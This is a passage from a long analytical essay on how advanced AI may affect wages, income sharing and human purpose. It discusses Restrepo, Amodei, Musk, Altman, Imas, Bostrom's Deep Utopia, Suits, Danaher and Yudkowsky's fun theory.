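Yet Restrepo also shows that wages as a whole don't fall below their level before AI. In the example, a person who used to write one report an hour can make a visit instead and exchange it for up to five reports. The wage is only $5, but a report now costs $1. More generally, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. In an efficient market, they would work outside the zone only if their work was worth at least as much there. This reasoning applies to workers as a group, and some of them could still lose.

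It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce things. But people need land for housing, and data centres need land and energy. If the owners of AI bid up rents, some people might be unable to afford a room even if AI makes reports cheap. Restrepo concedes that the proof fails in this case. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, but the model doesn't guarantee that this would happen fast enough.

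The end state may also be far off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. By those estimates, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, though AI may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job. If computing stays scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages adjust smoothly. But if computing is plentiful and AI lacks only the right algorithm for each task, a surgeon's pay could rise while AI still can't do one last part of the job, then drop suddenly when it can, so anyone starting ten years of training would be gambling on when that happens.

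*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) offers workers more hope. It adds the assumption that physical work costs much more to automate than mental work, and finds that labour can then keep a positive share of income. In the example, an AI-hour would still yield 100 reports but hardly any visits. Amodei doubts that this will protect workers for long, because powerful AI would speed up the design of robots. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues, against Restrepo, that humans "will indeed be missed", because people will still need to set goals, check AI's work and accept liability for it. Checking offers workers little protection in mathematics, where software can verify proofs. The need for people to accept liability may last longer, because it depends on what the law requires, not on who is more skilled.

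### Meaning without being needed

Restrepo ends by discussing human purpose, arguing that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

Amodei writes that it is very likely a mistake to think a task meaningless simply because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and doesn't care that someone else is much quicker. People could still devote years to difficult projects with no economic value, and he believes that meaning comes mostly from human relationships. In the second essay, he adds that society will have to stop tying self-worth to economic value and may handle the change badly.

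This is convincing about cycling, but it conflates being outdone with being unneeded. A village doctor may be far from the best in the world, but the patients still need this one because the best doctors are elsewhere. They would no longer need this doctor if they each had a better one on their phone, whereas a cyclist can enjoy a ride just as much when others are faster. Amodei compares the projects of the future to doing research and founding companies, but people usually do those things because they want a discovery or a product that wouldn't otherwise exist.

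*Does meaning require authorship?* (Gervet, 2026) makes this objection. Gervet credits Amodei with taking seriously the idea that AI would drive science and the economy, and asks whether humans would then be authors of history or "only its audience". A scientist wants to make the discovery, and a teacher wants to shape the next generation. Gervet fears that people will have plenty to do but that none of it will matter.

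Hardly anyone has ever shaped history, and most people seem to find meaning without doing so. The objection is stronger on a smaller scale. A teacher wants to make a difference to thirty children and would mind if they learned just as well without her. Relationships do leave people some ways to make a difference, because a frightened child wants a particular parent and not the world's most skilled comforter. But Amodei doubts that the human touch will protect many jobs. He notes that many people find AI easier to talk to than a therapist, and that his sister, during a difficult pregnancy, preferred Claude's bedside manner to that of her care providers. If AI can compete with nurses and therapists for people's trust, it may compete with friends as well. How well relationships can fill a life is partly a factual question, and people who already live without paid work provide some evidence.

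Cures are the benefit Amodei is surest of, but Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* that they don't address the public's fear of becoming unnecessary, because work gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives. Teslo suspects that AI leaders keep promising to cure cancer because modern societies know how to value health and comfort but have lost much of the language for discussing a worthwhile life that religion and civic life once supplied. Teslo, who has a background in biology, doesn't think the vague promise of cures is worth "a form of permanent deprecation of most humans' existence".

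People with cancer might reasonably disagree, and nearly half of the Americans in Anthropic's survey put curing disease among their top three hopes for AI. Amodei doesn't claim that cures settle the question of meaning, and he admits to "a lack of clear answers" on it. But Teslo's worry applies to his account because he expects AI to speed up biology by doing nearly everything that biologists do. The cures and the loss of the biologists' role would have the same cause, so it would be hard to have one without the other.

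Until then, Amodei sees no shortage of purpose. He says the good outcome will take "a huge amount of effort and struggle by many brave and dedicated people", and he wants companies, governments and citizens to take part. That gives a safety researcher or a health official plenty to do for the next few years, but it helps a twenty-year-old less, because they would spend most of a very long life in the world that came afterwards.

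## Elon Musk and Sam Altman: work as optional

Amodei admits that nobody has worked out how people would earn a living once machines can do their jobs. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, expects machines to produce so much that everyone will have a high income whether they work or not. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also expects enormous wealth but thinks governments will have to share it out. He expects people to go on working, possibly harder than now, though he and Musk are often quoted as if they made the same forecast. Both men have a commercial interest in their forecasts, since OpenAI makes AI and Musk's companies make AI and humanoid robots, so their confidence alone isn't much evidence.

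### Musk's universal high income

Musk has made this forecast for years. In 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that AI could bring an "age of abundance" with a "universal high income" (Hilotin, *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*, 2026). He chose "high" to contrast with a universal basic income, which usually covers only the essentials. In May 2024 he told a conference in Paris that "probably none of us will have a job", though people could still work as a hobby (Slashdot, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Eliminate Our Need to Work at Jobs*, 2024).

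In November 2025, Fortune reported, Musk extended the forecast to money, guessing that it "will stop being relevant" if AI and robotics improve for long enough. He later told the investor Ray Dalio, who was donating to savings accounts for children, that nobody would need to save. Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'* reports that he expects work to become optional in 10 to 20 years, or between about 2035 and 2045.

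On September 29, 2026, Musk said at the White House that abundance was the most likely result of AI, and that everyone in the world could have better medical care than he gets. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, writes that a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed, citing the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand.

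This reply fits badly with what Musk said in Paris. The people who calculated interest found other jobs and lived on the wages. If that happens again, nobody needs a universal high income. But if nobody has a job, the reporter's question still needs an answer, because someone has to decide who gets the robot surgeon's time and who pays for it. Fortune noted that Musk had given no details of how the income would work.

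Musk's inspiration is the Culture novels of Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines run a society without scarcity. The machines also make most of the big decisions, so the people are rich and free but not really in charge. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis once asked Musk whether money would lose its value just as he became a multi-trillionaire, and Musk answered, "Yeah, pretty much." Fortune recalled the exchange in June 2026, when SpaceX's stock market listing took Musk's fortune past $1.1 trillion.

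Musk considers abundance the default because he thinks it is the most probable outcome, but he doesn't think it certain. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 or 20%. Even if abundance is quite likely, it makes sense to keep saving for retirement, despite his advice. Someone who saves unnecessarily misses a few holidays, while someone who follows his advice reaches 70 with no savings if he is wrong. His other advice to young people, to get the broadest education they can across the arts and sciences, is much safer.

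### Altman's dividend

Altman's plan for sharing the wealth from AI predates ChatGPT. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) called the AI revolution "unstoppable" but warned that most people would end up worse off if policy didn't adapt. So he expected the wealth to arrive by default, but not its fair distribution.

Altman proposed an American Equity Fund. Companies above a certain size would give it 2.5% of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. Every adult citizen would get an equal payment, partly in cash and partly in shares. He preferred shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits or move them abroad, and because people who own part of the economy want it to do well.

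Altman valued American companies at about $50 trillion and private land at about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would reduce their value by 15%, leaving $136 trillion. A 2.5% tax would then raise $3.4 trillion a year, or roughly $13,500 for each of 250 million adults. In 2021 this was slightly more than the official poverty guideline for an American living alone. Altman expected the payment to buy much more by the time people received it, because AI would have made most things cheaper.

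In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman forecast that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, which it has done in mathematics, and thought robots might do useful tasks in 2027. "Whole classes of jobs" would disappear, but people would find new ones, as they did after the industrial revolution. He suggested that a medieval farmer would think many of today's jobs are fake, and that the jobs of the distant future may look just as fake to us but feel important to the people who do them.

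Altman's policy ideas have since moved further from cash. In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which Altman called a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The paper proposes a public fund, financed at first partly by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to citizens. It also suggests higher taxes on capital gains, possible taxes on automated labour, and trials of a four-day week at full pay. A month later Altman said fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, according to Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026). He prefers to give people a stake in a public fund or a share of computing power.

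But Altman doesn't expect people to stop working. In July he said on a podcast that technology is always supposed to bring a four-hour week and never does, and "I don't expect AI to change that". Tangermann (2026), writing for the news site Futurism, quotes his view that people will be "much busier" than they expected after superintelligence, and will complain about it while being secretly happy. According to TechRadar, he reasoned that people always want more and judge their lives against other people's. Keynes also recognized that some needs depend on comparison with others, but he thought they would matter less as people grew rich. The record since 1930 supports Altman more than Keynes on this point.

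But wanting to work doesn't help if nobody wants the work. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that earlier technologies were tools, which left people as the most capable agents. If AI is better at everything, it will also be better at the new jobs, except those that only have value when a human does them. Mowshowitz gives the example of chess, where a human and a computer together could for a while beat a computer alone, until the human stopped adding anything. People still play each other, but without the computer's help, because playing with it would be pointless.

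Chess is more popular than ever, so this example partly supports Altman. But very few players earn a living from it. The rest play for fun and need an income from somewhere else.

### Why machines that build machines make things cheap

The price of a loaf of bread covers the wages of the baker, the driver and the farmer. It also covers the flour, the van and the oven, and much of what those cost goes to the people who made them. If machines do all this work, the price no longer includes wages at any stage. Altman's example is a house that robots build on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials from the site. Building it costs little more than renting the robots, and if other robots made those robots, the rent is low too.

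This could happen quickly once it starts, because the robots can build more robots. If a million robots could build another million in a year, and the total kept doubling every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. Altman describes a loop like this, in which robots mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, chips and data centres. He expects the cost of AI to fall close to the cost of the electricity it uses.

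"Moore's Law for everything" means that prices halve every two years, as the price of a given amount of computing did for decades. After ten years, everything would cost one thirty-second of what it did, and Altman's $13,500 would buy what $432,000 bought at the start. American consumer prices instead rose by more than a fifth in the five years after the essay appeared. That is a reason not to count on cheap goods when choosing a pension, though it isn't a fair test of a forecast about robots that don't yet exist.

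Low costs also don't guarantee low prices. A drug company with a patent can charge thousands of dollars for a pill that costs pennies to make, and a firm that owned the only good robots could do something similar. The argument depends on competition between the owners of the machines. It also depends on access to land, since the house in Altman's example is cheap only because the owner already has land to build it on.

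### What stays scarce

Robots can't make more seafront, so if everyone's income rises tenfold and the number of seafront houses stays the same, we should expect their price to rise about tenfold, and the same people will live in them as before. Altman makes a version of this point when he calls land "one of the few truly finite assets" and predicts that AI will raise its value. He proposed taxing land partly for that reason.

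Status is scarce in an even stricter way, because only one person can be the best tennis player in a town, however rich the town is. Human attention is scarce too, because a person has perhaps sixteen waking hours a day and no machine can add to the number of people who might listen to a song or come to a wedding. This scarcity is a problem for Musk's claim that money will become irrelevant. A society with unlimited food and medicine would still need some way to decide who gets the seafront house, and without money it would have to use something else, such as queues, lotteries or political favour.

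The economist Alex Imas sees this scarcity as a source of jobs. In *What Will Be Scarce?*, he argues that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, spending and employment will move to what he calls the relational sector. He defined it on the Dwarkesh Podcast as goods and services for which a human's involvement is part of the value. A handmade bowl or a live concert would count, and a cup of coffee from a barista who remembers you might too. Fortune cites Starbucks as an example of a company betting on human contact.

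Baumol's cost disease is an economic theory of why spending moves towards work that machines can't speed up. A string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did in 1800, but the players' wages have to keep up with those in factories. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods, and people who want the same number of concerts spend more of their income on them. Imas adds a second cause, which he considers very important. As people get richer, they soon have enough food and clothing and want more of other things. This change in demand helped move workers off farms, and he expects it to move workers into different jobs again.

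Suppose a household has an income of 100 and spends 90 on things that machines could make and 10 on things that need a human. AI then cuts the price of the machine-made things to a tenth. The household can now buy twice as much of them for 18, which leaves 82 for concerts, carers and handmade bowls. This is why Imas says that the usual fear about AI and jobs gets the economics "backward", as quoted in Chicago Booth's *AI Makes Labor Cheap And Human Touch More Valuable* (2026).

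AI also doesn't cap wages in the relational sector as it does elsewhere, because it can't replace a human for buyers who want one. This work gives people a better kind of purpose than a hobby does, because somebody needs them to turn up.

The example only works if the household still has its income of 100. If that income came from a job that AI has taken, the household can't pay for concerts, and neither can its neighbours. The money now goes to the people who own the machines. They can hire many cooks and musicians, but a small number of people can fit only so many dinners and concerts into an evening. Income spread across many people would create far more relational jobs than income concentrated among a few, so Imas's argument works much better if income is already widely shared.

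It is also unclear how much people will pay for a human when they have a good alternative. Altman thinks we are "hard-wired to care about other people" and don't care much about machines. But Amodei's sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to that of her human carers, and most people seem happy to get cash from a machine. The relational sector may well include much of the work at weddings but little customer service.

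### Sharing the gains

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 in pay and the owners of companies and land receive 40. AI then raises output to 500, but total pay falls to 25 because machines do most of the work, and the owners receive the other 475. The society produces five times as much as before, but most of its members earn less than half of what they did.

The government could bring workers back to 60 by transferring only 35, about 7% of the owners' new income. To give workers the full fivefold gain, it would have to transfer 275, or about 58%.

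| | Workers | Owners | Share of owners' income transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | none |
| After AI, no transfer | 25 | 475 | none |
| Workers' old income restored | 60 | 440 | about 7% |
| Everyone five times richer | 300 | 200 | about 58% |

Even after a 58% tax, the owners, like the workers, would be five times as rich as before. With the 7% tax, the owners would be eleven times as rich. Workers would then have their old income, with cheaper goods already counted, but they would have to bid for land against people with eleven times as much money as before. A family might be able to afford any medicine but not a house, which is a good reason to think restoring pay isn't enough.

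Altman's tax falls between the two. If companies and land earn 10% a year, a tax of 2.5% of their value takes a quarter of the income they produce. In the example, this would raise about 119 and bring the workers to 144 if they received all of it. If the assets earn only 5%, the same tax takes half.

The arithmetic assumes that the tax doesn't reduce output or drive the machines abroad, which it might, and that workers and owners live in the same country. Musk promises better medicine to everyone in the world, but an American fund pays Americans, and a country with no AI companies has much less to tax. The panel at OpenAI's discussion of its proposals, *Event Replay* (2026), accepted a responsibility to people in low-income countries, though it is hard to see which government would collect the money for them.

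The owners would also need a reason to agree. Altman argued in 2021 that politicians who backed his fund would become enormously popular. Mowshowitz thinks a very rich society would probably treat its poorer members well, but that nothing would force its elite to do so. People whose work nobody needs can't go on strike, so their political influence may shrink along with their wages. This is a reason to start the fund early, while workers still have some leverage. Altman did suggest making small payments soon, but his plan would have phased in the full tax rates only after the economy had grown by 50%, and by then workers might have lost that leverage.

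### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think forecasts of this sort rest on a wrong premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject both the utopian and the catastrophic default because both treat AI as something like a new species. They compare it instead with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

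Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a technology from its use. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. A better model does little to speed up that work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI and to spend more of their working time supervising it. On this view, a twenty-year-old should train for a career, expect it to change a good deal, and disregard claims that saving is pointless.

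AI's proofs in mathematics show that capabilities have grown faster than many sceptics expected, but not how quickly hospitals will change. Even OpenAI's panel said of the new models that "society has not digested them yet", and compared the moment to the last weeks before the COVID lockdowns. The disagreement is about how long society will take to absorb them. The comparison with electricity may mislead, because a sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of installing itself, while an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory.

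### Work and human dignity

All of these plans treat the loss of work mainly as a loss of income. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, as Newsweek reported in *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). He took his name partly in honour of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical defended industrial workers. Catholic teaching since then has treated work as much more than a way to earn money. John Paul II made the argument most fully in *Laborem Exercens* (1981), writing that people change the world through work and also fulfil themselves as human beings. If he was right, a person with a universal high income and nothing to do would still be missing part of a good life.

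But plenty of jobs fulfil nobody. A man who packs boxes for forty years while a supervisor times him may feel that he has dignity only outside work. John Paul II accepted that work can also degrade people, and insisted that work exists for people and not the other way round. If a machine could pack the boxes, it would be odd to keep the job for the worker's benefit.

John Paul II also defined work more broadly than employment, as any human activity, manual or intellectual, and he specifically praised the labour of raising children and running a home. So a woman who gives up an office job to look after her father is still working in his sense. An income that didn't depend on a job would make that choice easier. The objection is strongest against a future in which people do nothing, which neither Musk nor Altman predicts.

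But it still has some force against the future they do predict. Musk has compared work in that world to growing vegetables in your garden when you could buy them from a shop. Gardeners get satisfaction from their vegetables, but they know that dinner doesn't depend on them, and most have other people who depend on them. Many Americans seem to want more than a hobby, since respondents in the Blue Rose poll preferred a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. A government could provide the jobs, but if a machine could do them better, the workers would know that the jobs existed for their sake. Only work that someone wants a human to do would avoid this problem, so it again matters how large Imas's relational sector can be.

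If computers and robots can do everything better than you, Musk himself asked in Paris in 2024, "does your life have meaning?" He suggested that people might still have a role in giving meaning to AI, but didn't explain what that would involve day to day.

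## Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia: purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book of more than 500 pages, Nick Bostrom takes up Musk's question about meaning and asks what people would live for if AI turned out well. Musk's published endorsement of the book is one word, "Yeah." Bostrom, a philosopher who used to run the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, is best known for *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how AI might end in disaster.

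### The solved world

Bostrom asks readers to suppose that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of the wealth it brings. Technology can then do every practical task better than people can, which he calls a "solved world". In a more extreme version, the "plastic" world, people can also reshape their bodies and minds. Someone who hates practising the piano could edit their brain to enjoy it, or to play perfectly without practice.

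Bostrom supposes abundance but doesn't forecast it or claim that it is the default. The Kirkus Reviews review of *Deep Utopia* quotes his remark that we seem "in no imminent danger of running out of woe". In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he said that people would first have to solve alignment, avoid using AI for war and oppression, and treat AI systems decently if any of them turn out to matter morally. He thinks most effort should go into meeting these conditions, and in a 2026 paper he considered how much risk is worth accepting on the way. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* reports that when a journalist asked Bostrom whether the world was heading for utopia or dystopia, he answered, "We're moving towards both, rapidly".

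Bostrom has two reasons for studying a world that may never exist. First, people may soon have to choose what kind of future they want, and he would like them to have thought about it beforehand. Second, extreme conditions can separate values that normally occur together, which is why he compares the solved world to a particle accelerator. For example, a woman who cooks for her family may enjoy cooking, save money, keep up her grandmother's recipes and stop her children from going hungry. She doesn't need to ask which of these matters most to her until a machine removes the need to save money and feeds her children.

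### Shallow and deep redundancy

Bostrom separates two ways people could become redundant. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs, except for a few that might survive for a while because customers want a conscious being to do them. People would then have to fill their time with other things. He considers this a relatively superficial problem because children and retired people already live without jobs, and nobody regards that as a failure. His remedy is a leisure culture, with schools that teach people to enjoy conversation, nature, art and sport instead of preparing them to be useful. This is close to Keynes's answer to his "permanent problem".

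Deep redundancy means that most leisure loses its point as well. Hammerton's (2024) review gives two of Bostrom's examples. Tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they sleep, so nobody would need to exercise, and an AI could write new knowledge directly into their brains, so nobody would need to study. People could still go running, but it would no longer make them any fitter.

Raising a child keeps most of its purpose under shallow redundancy. A father who loses his job to a machine no longer supports his daughter financially, and he has less reason to push her towards a career. But he has more time to read to her and comfort her, and she'll suffer if he does these things badly. He may well be a better father than when he came home tired from work.

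Deep redundancy threatens even parenting. Bostrom writes that a superintelligent AI could build a "perfect parent substitute", and that parents who insisted on "DIY parenting" would be slightly harming their children. Ginevra Davis's review in Arena Magazine, *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes the substitute as a nanny "flawed in all the right ways", presumably because a child has to learn to live with imperfect people. People can usually justify doing something a machine does better by saying they enjoy it, but parents can't easily give that reason if their choice would harm their child.

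The example assumes that what is good for a child doesn't depend on who provides it. A girl who learns that her father handed her over to a machine because it told better bedtime stories might feel abandoned, and that harm counts against using the machine. In a plastic world the machine could remove the feeling, but many people would see that as a second harm. Whether parenting survives deep redundancy therefore depends on whether a child's wish for her own parent is a need to meet or a defect to repair. Even if parenting does survive, spending 20 years bringing up children would take up only 2% of a 1,000-year life.

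### The five defences

Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together. Without the need to earn money for rent or brush their teeth, people might lose their shape and become contented "pleasure blobs". He proposes five defences against this, each adding to the one before.

Bostrom begins with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they associate it with drug addicts on dirty mattresses. Technology could provide something much better. Scott Alexander, in *Book Review*, imagines a walk through the woods at sunrise with the joy you felt at the birth of your first child, followed by a different kind of bliss in the afternoon. Bostrom says that pleasure might turn out to be the most important thing. But pleasure doesn't help much with purpose, because a person who is already perfectly happy has no reason to do one thing rather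 than another.

Pleasure can also come from attending to something worthwhile, such as a beautiful painting or a deep truth. Bostrom calls this the texture of experience and compares it with traditional ideas of heaven, in which souls contemplate God. People with enhanced minds could appreciate art that nobody alive today would understand.

Over a billion years, people might run out of interesting things to do. Bostrom suggests that some pleasures are renewable, since a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be as good as one on your 100th. People could also edit themselves so that they never got bored, but he doesn't think this fully solves the problem, because their lives could still be boring. He cites a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who has rewired himself to love carving chair legs and has carved hundreds of thousands of them.

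The third defence is activity for its own sake. People could dance, walk the dog or talk all night without needing a result to justify it. But many activities people think they value for themselves turn out to have a practical part. A keen gardener may say she doesn't care about the vegetables, but might lose interest if the garden grew better whenever she left it alone. Dancing is less open to this objection, since people don't usually do it for a practical result.

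People can also create an artificial purpose by setting themselves a goal and ruling out the shortcuts. A golfer wants to get the ball in the hole using only a club, so having an AI put it there wouldn't help. Bostrom accepts that such purposes are fake "in some sense", because nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. They won't satisfy a person who wants to do something that needs doing.

The last defence, social and cultural entanglement, is meant to supply purposes that people haven't simply made up for themselves. Suppose Ben cares about Anna, and Anna wants him to write the speech for her wedding himself. An AI could write a better speech, but not the one she wants, so Ben has a real reason to write it. The same is true of a child's drawing for her parents, and of traditions that robots can't keep up on people's behalf. Imas expects this preference for human involvement to provide paid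 jobs, while Bostrom needs it only to provide reasons to act. He thinks such reasons already exist, but more urgent needs hide them, as daylight hides the stars.

Bostrom calls the bare version of this defence "a bit hokey". Alexander imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber can save someone from sadness. In a plastic world the first person could delete the sadness, so the climb is necessary only because they choose not to. Older commitments are more convincing. If your late grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, she can't change her mind, and a machine can't fulfil her wish because it isn't her descendant. The defence also depends on people continuing to want things from each other, and Bostrom admits that some may come to prefer AI companions.

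### Suits and a life of games

Bostrom's account of golf closely resembles the account of games that the philosopher Bernard Suits gave decades earlier. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits (1978) defined playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) sets out his fuller definition, which has four parts. The player pursues a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The player may use only certain means to reach it. The rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. And the player accepts the rules only because they make the activity possible.

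The last part distinguishes games from other activities with restrictive rules. A surgeon also follows rules that forbid quicker methods, but accepts them to protect the patient, so surgery isn't a game. Golfers don't wish they could use their hands, as the New Statesman (2019) puts it, and a mountain climber would turn down a helicopter ride.

The hero of Suits's book is the Grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ants worked. He imagines a utopia where machines respond to people's thoughts and supply whatever they want. Nobody has to work, and people have no troubles with one another. He argues that there would be no art either, because art is about people's hopes, failures and moral dilemmas, which would no longer exist. A carpenter might still enjoy building houses, but Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* explains that this would be a game, because robots could put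 up the house at once and a carpenter who hammers in every nail is choosing an inefficient method for the sake of the activity. The same goes for a scientist who works on a problem that machines have already solved.

Suits concludes that only games would be left. He also thinks that work is good mainly because it frees people to do things that are good in themselves, so a life of games would be the "ideal of existence". But people in utopia could also happily talk with friends over dinner or listen to birdsong, and neither is a game, because neither involves trying to overcome an obstacle. Suits has a better case that achievement would survive only in games.

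Yorke objects that nobody can judge whether this life would be ideal, because people who have always had practical needs can't imagine a culture without them. Suits urged people to start designing the games of utopia now, but said almost nothing about what those games would be like. Such a life may be easier to imagine than Yorke thinks. Retired people play bridge for years without needing to, and there is no obvious reason they would stop if their practical needs were met.

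### Whether an invented goal can give purpose

Invented goals can give people reasons to act. A golfer who wants to break 80 has a reason to practise putting. It is harder to say whether people can get purpose from a goal they adopted only to have a goal.

Artificial purpose seems to work only where the activity is worth doing anyway. Suppose a man with nothing to do decides to count the bricks in his street. If he gets bored at brick 400, he has no reason to continue, because he only wanted a goal and can easily find another. Golf is a better choice because it is absorbing and difficult, and people play it with friends. These reasons don't depend on wanting a goal for its own sake.

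Even good games motivate people less strongly than needs do. A climber who loses interest halfway up a mountain can turn back without leaving anyone worse off, but a surgeon can't abandon an operation halfway through. Obligations like the surgeon's get many people out of bed on a bad day, even though people often complain about them. Team sports can partly replace these obligations, since a goalkeeper who leaves at half-time lets down ten other players. This relies on social entanglement, the fifth defence, so the fourth defence works best when combined with it.

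It may also matter that the obstacles are optional. In *31 Laws of Fun*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), an AI researcher now best known for arguing that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, wrote that a shortcut makes a challenge feel less real even to someone who refuses to take it. Mountaineers don't seem to mind that helicopters exist, but they can still die on the mountain, whereas in a solved world a machine could always rescue them. Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia doesn't apply and no rescue comes. Alexander likes this idea more than anything else in the book, but asks what should happen when someone who has fallen into a crevasse changes their mind and begs for help. People would have to settle such questions through politics, and he thinks this could itself give them something meaningful to do, provided humans still make the decisions.

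Suits and Alexander each imagine people who forget that their goals are artificial. In an unpublished story by Suits that Yorke describes, the bored inhabitants of a paradise restrict themselves with unnecessary rules. Later generations forget that anyone chose the rules, work hard to escape from scarcity, succeed, and are bored again. Alexander wonders whether people might spend a century living as Napoleon in a simulation, with little or no memory of who they really are. If people need to forget, then knowing that nothing depends on them must spoil something. Suits seems to have worried about this, because his Grasshopper dreams that everyone is already playing games without knowing it, and that the people he convinces of this cease to exist.

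An invented goal can organise a week or a year, and for some people perhaps a whole life. For people whose main aim was to be useful, it is a poor substitute, because they wanted to meet a need that would exist without them.

### Danaher's virtual utopia

John Danaher, the philosopher behind the "severance problem", recommends a life of this kind, while Bostrom says he isn't trying to sell utopia. *Automation and Utopia* (Danaher, 2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate, and that society should hasten the end of work. Danaher worries more about automation in the rest of life, where machines could manipulate people, take over their achievements, and turn them into "moral patients", who receive benefits but no longer change anything.

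Danaher considers two responses. In the first, which he calls the cyborg utopia, people merge with machines to keep up with them, but he thinks this would be risky and less attractive than it first appears. He prefers a virtual utopia, in which people invent games and explore virtual worlds. According to Vector's *Automation and Utopia*, he believes it would preserve human agency and let many different utopias exist side by side. He also denies that this means giving up reality, because he thinks people often misjudge which things are real and which are virtual. A league title matters only because people agree that it does, and a friendship that began in an online game is a real friendship.

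This answers the objection that virtual life is fake better than the objection that it is cut off from the outside world. A player's choices have real effects inside the game and on the other players, but a doctor who wanted to cure malaria won't be satisfied with curing it in a simulation. In effect, Danaher advises the doctor to want something else. His view of work is also hard to test, because he can always say that a contented worker hasn't noticed the harm. Many of the workers in Jacobs's survey valued their job chiefly for its own sake, and Danaher's theory alone doesn't show that they are all wrong.

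### Criticism of Bostrom's answers

The economist Robin Hanson finds it hard to care about Bostrom's question. He thinks it unlikely that people like us would long remain rich, peaceful and in full control of a world of far more capable creatures, and he'd rather know what those creatures would do. He also thinks Bostrom has asked what would satisfy academics in rich Western countries, and that the book has little to offer people in other times who wanted honour, conquest or countless descendants.

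Bostrom can easily answer the first point, because he only supposes that things go well. The second is harder. He accepts that people in a solved world might have to give up some of their present values, and he suggests asking for the best trajectory instead of the best final state. But if people gradually edit themselves until they no longer want a purpose, the problem disappears without anyone solving it. Someone today could reasonably see that as a loss, even if nobody in the future would.

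Hammerton challenges Bostrom on meaning. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value, which would be impossible if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that a virtuous person could still love and appreciate what is good, and asks why that isn't enough. His own theory is that meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and is directed at something beyond it.

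Hammerton thinks this theory is worth considering but that Bostrom doesn't properly defend it against its rivals. He also wants to know how to weigh one value against another. Life in utopia might have less meaning but much more joy, and Bostrom doesn't say how much joy would make up for a given loss of meaning. The book takes the form of a week of lectures, and a fictional dean stops the last one before the audience hears the meaning of life. Bostrom says he wrote it to help readers think, not to prove a thesis. That is a fair aim, but he also describes himself as optimistic about life in a solved world, and it is hard to see why readers should share his optimism without some way to weigh the gains against the losses.

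Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. He imagines a computer that knows your genes and the perfect training programme, and can predict exactly how much you'll be able to lift in two years. A weightlifting contest would then only show who had missed a session. He also complains that Bostrom's many stories, about foxes and a space heater, are never set in utopia, though he isn't sure he could write one that was.

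A story set in a utopia would be a useful test of whether the utopia's parts fit together, but not necessarily of whether people would enjoy living there, because lives may need much less trouble than stories do. For example, few people would read a novel about a marriage that went well for fifty years, even though many would like such a marriage.

### Yudkowsky's Fun Theory

Yudkowsky worked on the same problem fifteen years before Bostrom's book, in a series of essays on "fun theory" that he finished in January 2009. The essays are about how people could keep enjoying life once all their needs are easy to satisfy. Bostrom assumes that machines do everything and looks for what is left for people, whereas Yudkowsky would design the future so that machines don't do everything.

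He recommends replacing "low-quality drudgery" with "high-quality challenge" instead of abolishing work. He thinks people should do interesting things with their own minds and bodies, and grow stronger over time. They should be able to make mistakes and suffer in proportion, so that touching a hot stove causes a blister but two seconds of inattention never puts anyone in a wheelchair. He also warns against offering people perfect artificial lovers, because people would then need each other less.

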